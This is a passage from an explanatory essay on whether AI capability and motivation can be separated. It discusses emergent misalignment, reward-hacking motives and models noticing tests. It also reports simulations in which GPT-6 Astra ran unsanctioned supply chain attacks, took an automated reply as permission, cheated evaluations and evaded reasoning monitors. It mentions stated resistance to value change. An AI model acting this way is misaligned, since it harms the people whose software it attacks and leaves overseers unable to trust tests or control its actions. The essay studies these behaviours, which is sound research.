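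That reply limits the claim to contests that the more intelligent side is likely to win. Selection favours intelligence only when its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and in other contests they may not. For the wasps, the drawbacks of fast learning apparently outweighed its benefits once researchers stopped selecting for it.

Another objection, which the essay treats as the crux, is that an AI with a narrow goal might win early and then prevent any rival from appearing. The essay answers that the winner would still need intelligence to repair itself, watch for new threats and control its descendants. This is probably true, but the winner could use intelligence for these tasks without valuing it for its own sake. The essay adds that real neural networks are untidy and may not keep their goals fixed. If so, the winner's goal might drift, but without competition to select for valuing intelligence,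 it could drift in any direction.

The objection about instrumental goals seems the most damaging. A paperclip maker could put off making paperclips until it had won. The essay answers that having to translate its goal into instrumental ones would still put it at a disadvantage. The size of that disadvantage depends on how much of its resources the translation uses, which the essay doesn't estimate. In the earlier example of two AIs that double their resources every year, the one that gave up a tenth of its resources each year fell to almost none of the total within fifty years. If translation uses only 1% a year, the paperclip maker still has about 38% of the total by then.

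An agent that values intelligence would also have a translation problem. Definitions of intelligence differ over which environments count and how much, and a better understanding of minds could show that the concept covers more than one thing, as chemistry showed that jade is two different minerals. Such an agent might also spend too much energy on thinking. If an extra calculation uses five units of energy and brings in three, for a net loss of two, an agent that wants paperclips will skip it, but one that wants intelligence for its own sake may do it anyway.

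Still, valuing a means for its own sake can help an agent that plans badly. Taylor's *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* gives an example from the video game Minecraft. Learning programs that get a reward only for beating the game fail in practice, while programs that also get rewards for exploring and gathering resources are much more likely to beat it. The work on optimal rewards found the same pattern, but the benefit of curiosity disappeared once an agent could plan far enough ahead. If that holds more generally, selection would favour a love of learning more strongly in agents with limited foresight than in the highly intelligent ones Land has in mind.

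## How training changes capability and motives in AI models

Engineers can start from two exact copies of a language model, train them on different material, and test both before and after. Apart from some randomness in training, any difference between the copies comes from what the engineers did. Neither natural selection nor a breeder can start from exact copies. Tryon's bright and dull rats, for example, came from different parents, and chance made the two lines differ further. Engineers who train AI models should therefore have the best chance of changing intelligence while holding motivation fixed.

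Intelligence and motivation are hard to treat as separate variables in a language model because it has no separate place for each. The model is a neural network with billions of weights. Pretraining adjusts them until the model is good at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage, as does its familiarity with characters, from patient teachers to con men. Post-training then adjusts the same weights so that the model behaves as an assistant. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which a grader's score for each answer serves as the reward. The same weights therefore hold what the model learns about how to solve problems and which ones to solve, much as one gene can affect several traits.

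AI researchers usually distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do, from its propensity, which is what it tends to do. Propensity is a broader idea than motivation, because a tendency may be only a habit, but a change in motive should change what the model tends to do.

### Motives that earn the same reward

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, proposed a simple account of how training shapes motives. Training rewards behaviour, and whatever inside the model led to the rewarded behaviour gains influence over what the model does later. To predict a model's motives, we should therefore ask how each possible motive would make it behave in training and how much reward that behaviour would earn.

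Different motives often lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a developer rewards a model for writing programs that pass a set of tests. The model might write good programs because it wants to help the user, because it wants a high score, or because it wants the developer to release it so that it can pursue some other goal later. If all these motives lead to the same programs, the reward can't favour one over another, just as an observer can't separate an agent's planner from its reward by watching its behaviour. So Mallen and Shlegeris also consider which motives a model is likely to have had before this training or could most easily learn.

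Faulty grading can make training favor one motive over another when both would otherwise earn the same reward. Suppose that in 5 of every 100 tasks the tests are wrong, and only a program that cheats will pass. A model that wants to help earns reward on 95 tasks, while one that wants a high score earns it on all 100. Suppose each round of training multiplies a motive's influence by the share of tasks on which it earns reward. If the two motives start out equal, the wish to help has only 7% of the influence after 50 rounds. If it starts out 100 times as strong as the other, it still has 88% after 50 rounds, and the two become equal after about 90. Real training is not this simple, but the example shows how much can depend on how strong each motive is after pretraining and how long a small flaw in the grading goes uncorrected.

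Which motive training favours also depends on the model's ability. A model that can't find the cheat earns reward on 95 tasks whichever motive it has, so training favours neither. Once it can find the cheat, training on the same tasks with the same grader starts to favour the wish for a high score. Similarly, the level of drive that selection favoured in the foraging birds depended on their skill.

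### One model with several characters

The most direct evidence that intelligence and motivation can be separated comes from training the same model to take on different characters and checking its test scores. In *Open Character Training* (2025), Sharan Maiya and colleagues trained three openly available models to take on 11 characters, including a humorous, a caring and a malevolent one. They reported little or no effect on common tests of general capability.

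This result is much cleaner than any from the breeding experiments because each character started from the same weights. But similar scores can hide differences. If two models each get about 70% right on a test of 1,000 questions, a gap of up to four points could be chance, assuming their answers are independent. These tests also use short questions, so a sullen character might do as well on them as a cheerful one and still do much worse on a week-long task. Similarly, the measures that showed no disadvantage in the fast-learning wasps left out most of their behaviour.

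Developers also separate capability from motives in ordinary work. OpenAI has "helpful-only" versions of some of its models, which it trains to answer every request. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes tests of a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, then one of the company's main models. This version gave harmful answers to 7% of the test questions, all in a few narrow areas, but training it to answer every request had not made it malicious in general.

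Capability and restraint can also rise together. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is much better at computer hacking than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it is also harder to persuade to help with forbidden hacking. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its rules, compared with 59% for Sol. This figure measures only responses to forbidden requests, and a model that refuses them may still overstep when working on its own.

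### Narrow training with broad effects

Changing one part of a model's behavior without changing the rest has turned out to be hard. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which programming requests were answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave malicious answers about a fifth of the time. This broad change did not appear in a control where the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change, which seems to depend on what writing the code implied about the writer's character.

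Wang and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the result and extended it to bad advice about health, law, education, careers, money, car repair, mathematics and science. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers, and they asked the trained models 44 unrelated questions. A model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Models trained on correct answers did not change in this way. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice.

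The effect also occurs without examples to imitate. In another experiment, a grader rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for inaccurate answers. The model became broadly misaligned, even though a reward is only a number and carries far less information than thousands of written examples. Wang and colleagues infer that general malice is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it. Some of the models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

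The researchers looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits the activity inside a model into many features, each of which ideally stands for something a person could recognise. They compared about 2.1 million features before and after the bad training, picked out 1,000 candidates, and found the 10 that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. Turning up the strongest, a "toxic persona" feature, made an ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better.

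Steering of this kind comes close to changing only the model's propensities, but turning a feature up too far made its answers incoherent. The researchers therefore limited each change to keep incoherent answers at or below 10%. Altering a model's character without affecting its intelligence at all would require a more precise method.

Later work supports the explanation in terms of characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Steering single features made well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62% of cases and brought misaligned ones almost back to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text linked to the features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026)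 reports that the misbehaviour is broad but uneven, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicts which questions it will later answer badly. The new conduct therefore depends on what the model was already like, as one would expect from the behavioural selection model.

Breeders can hold a trait steady by selecting against increases in it, and researchers have tried the equivalent in AI training. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning schedule but found no strong runs in which the model learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better behaved in general. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews two attempts to penalise the unwanted trait during training. One penalty worked until the model went through the training material a second time, and the other failed because the model came to represent the trait in a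 different way. The paper's own method removes a small set of directions from the model's internal activity, and the misalignment did not return on a second pass. This result has to be compared with removing the same number of random directions, since any removal might weaken the training.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers a rival account, in which harmful training breaks down a language model's ability to play many characters and keep them apart, so that it no longer keeps the assistant separate from the villain. The paper proposes a good test, which is to train a model on harmful answers while also training it to keep each of its other characters as distinct as before. If the assistant still turns malicious, its character has changed without that ability breaking down.

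On either account, the evidence that intelligence and motivation are coupled is narrower than it may look. Emergent misalignment mostly links one kind of bad conduct to others, and learning to write insecure code doesn't make a model more intelligent. Models taught the same subjects correctly did not become malicious. Wang and colleagues also found that, after the insecure-code training, training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment. That is far too little text to rebuild a model's knowledge, so the knowledge must have survived both changes in conduct.

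In the case closest to ordinary capability training, models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks deceived more and interfered more with oversight, but did not become malicious in general. The effect was milder than in the other cases, but it is worrying because developers reward success at programming on a very large scale, and some of their tests will have faults.

### Preferences in larger models

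A different kind of evidence comes from comparing models of different ability. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes taken from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The model had to answer A or B. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders, many times, and fitted the answers with the following rule:

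P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here μx is the average value the model puts on outcome x, and σx² is the variance of that value from one occasion to the next. Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal bell curve. If x is worth one unit more than y on average and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better this rule fits, the more the model's answers resemble those of an agent with one consistent set of preferences.

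The fit improved as models became more capable, measured by their scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Cycles of preference, like the earlier one among tea, coffee and juice, became rare. The largest models produced a cycle in fewer than 1% of sets of three options, compared with the 25% expected if choices were made by coin toss. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time.

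More capable models also ranked the outcomes more similarly, were more opposed to gaining power by coercion, and were less willing to have their values changed in future. Their attitude to non-coercive power showed no trend. Intelligence and stated preferences are therefore correlated among these models, which counts against the purely statistical reading of orthogonality.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge as models grow, but some of the rise in coherence may reflect a growing ability to express preferences. To express a preference between a parrot and a change in property law, a model has to understand both options and keep track of which is A and which is B. A weak model that always answers "A" will appear indifferent between all options once the researchers average over the two orders, and preferences sampled from such answers will contain cycles about a quarter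 of the time. Better reading comprehension would raise its coherence score even if its motives stayed the same.

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that large models' preferences converge because the models learn from much the same text. Developers may also give their most capable models more post-training, which would make the effect of capability harder to isolate. The 23 models are therefore not 23 independent experiments. Comparing models with equal exam scores but different post-training would help. The researchers took a step in that direction by retraining a model to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its political bias fell, including in situations that were not in its training, so at least some of these preferences can change after pretraining.

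The choices were also hypothetical. Mazeika and colleagues say that today's models' stated dislike of having their values changed doesn't show that they actively resist it.

### When a model notices the test

In all these studies, the evidence about a model's motives is its behaviour in tests, and a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to reason about rules against covert action, such as secretly withholding information, and the rate of covert action in OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. They also found that over a training run focused on capabilities, the share of cases in which the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

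The researchers found evidence that this awareness affects behaviour, as models acted covertly less often when they believed they were being tested. A rise in awareness can therefore make a model look better behaved. Suppose, with invented rates, that a model misbehaves in 10% of the cases it takes to be real and 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 2% of tests, testers will see it misbehave in 9.8% of them. That figure falls to 8.1% if it recognises 20.6% of tests and to 1.9% if it recognises 90%, while its rate outside tests stays at 10%.

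Noticing a test is a capability, while behaving differently because of it is a propensity. The result means that tests of a model's motives become less reliable as the model improves, but it doesn't show that capability training changed the model's goals. The 20.6% figure is probably too low, because a model can notice something without writing it down.

The problem persists in newer models. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, GPT-6 Astra is remarkably aware of being evaluated, which raises the concern that it behaves well in order to pass. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade monitoring of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that instructed them to do so.

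### Attempts and successes in one simulation

A comparison published in September 2026 shows how easily capability can be mistaken for propensity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The tests involved no live systems, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

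It is natural to read this as a difference in character, with Astra over four times as inclined to break the rules. But the completion rate, like the foraging birds' catch, is a product, here of the attempt rate and the success rate, so many different pairs fit it. The splits in this table are invented, and all of them give AISI's two figures:

| Invented explanation | Astra attempts | Astra succeeds | Sol attempts | Sol succeeds |
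|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal inclination | 40% | 73% | 40% | 16% |
| Equal skill | 40% | 73% | 8.6% | 73% |
| Sol more inclined | 30% | 97% | 60% | 10.5% |

In the top row, the two models are equally willing to attack, but Astra is better at it. In the bottom row, Astra is more restrained than the other model.

Separate tests indicate that Astra is more skilled than Sol. AISI later ran OpenAI's models on its hardest simulated company network, this time with instructions to break in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while Sol never succeeded. A setup error gave the Astra models a better starting position than AISI intended, but the error can't explain the gap if Sol had the same advantage.

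When one model always succeeds and the other never does, their scores give no usable ratio. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, is more useful. On its easy challenges, the success rate rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra, a factor of 4.5. AISI's completion rates for the simulated attack differ by a factor of 4.6, so skill could explain almost the whole difference if the attack was about as hard as those challenges. On the medium challenges, the success rate only doubled, from 15% to 30%. If the attack was closer to these in difficulty, Astra must also have attempted it about 2.3 times as often as Sol.

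Some of AISI's findings suggest a difference in inclination. Astra carried out various unsanctioned activities, including steps short of a completed attack, at a higher rate than the other two models. GPT-5.5 was one of the strongest models AISI had tested on cyber tasks when it came out, so lack of skill may not fully explain its score of zero. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that only local parts of the environment were in scope, so misunderstanding vague instructions can't fully explain its attacks.

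Astra also often asked for permission before it attacked, which the other two models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Asking could be a sign of caution. But because only Astra received the reply, the models were no longer in the same situation, and the reply may have encouraged some of the attacks.

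In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 simulated tasks and 73 for Sol, although Astra went looking for login details more often. These results can all be correct, because a model may be careful in an office and reckless in a security exercise. A single figure for its propensity to take such actions therefore probably makes no sense. Astra may also have recognised more of the tests. AISI calls awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its own results, and this awareness could bias them in either direction, since a model that thinks nothing is real might attack more freely.

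It is no longer safe to assume that such behaviour stays in the laboratory. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October 2026, it published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack during that incident.

### Measurements that would separate the two

Testers could replace the invented splits with measured ones:

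| Measurement | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Attempts, counted separately from completed attacks | How often each model starts down this path |
| Success when testers instruct each model to attack in the same simulation | How capable each model is at this particular task |
| Attempts when Sol has enough help to succeed as often as Astra | Whether inclination differs at equal ability |
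| Attempts after a clear refusal of permission | How much the automated reply contributed |
| Attempts in more and less realistic versions | How much awareness of the simulation matters |

The second measurement, how often each model succeeds when told to attack, would by itself show much of how capability and inclination contribute to the gap. If Astra succeeded in 73% of those runs and Sol in 16%, both must have attempted an attack in about 40% of runs in AISI's test, and capability would explain the gap. If they succeeded in 80% and 60%, Astra must have attempted an attack in about 37% of runs and Sol in about 11%, and inclination would explain most of the gap. This assumes that a model tries equally hard with and without instructions.

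It may not be possible to measure capability and willingness separately, because a model's results on a test of either one depend on both. A model that refuses or deliberately holds back will score below its real ability, while one that cheats may score above it. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Measured capability also depends on how much computing power the testers allow. AISI found that raising the usual limits changed both the scores and how fast the best models seemed to be improving.

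Sol may also have made few attempts because it predicted that they would fail. In that case, ability affects the attempt rate as well as the success rate, so counting attempts won't separate ability from inclination. Giving Sol help would separate them. If Sol then attacked as often as Astra, the original difference was one of skill, including skill at recognising an opportunity. If Sol still attacked less often, the two models differ in inclination.

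*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to break into the simulated network, compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Both models always succeeded, so the newer one was faster but no more likely to succeed. If GPT-6.2 Astra were also no more likely to succeed when it tried the supply-chain simulation, and the runs were long enough for both models, a higher completion rate would have to come from trying more often.
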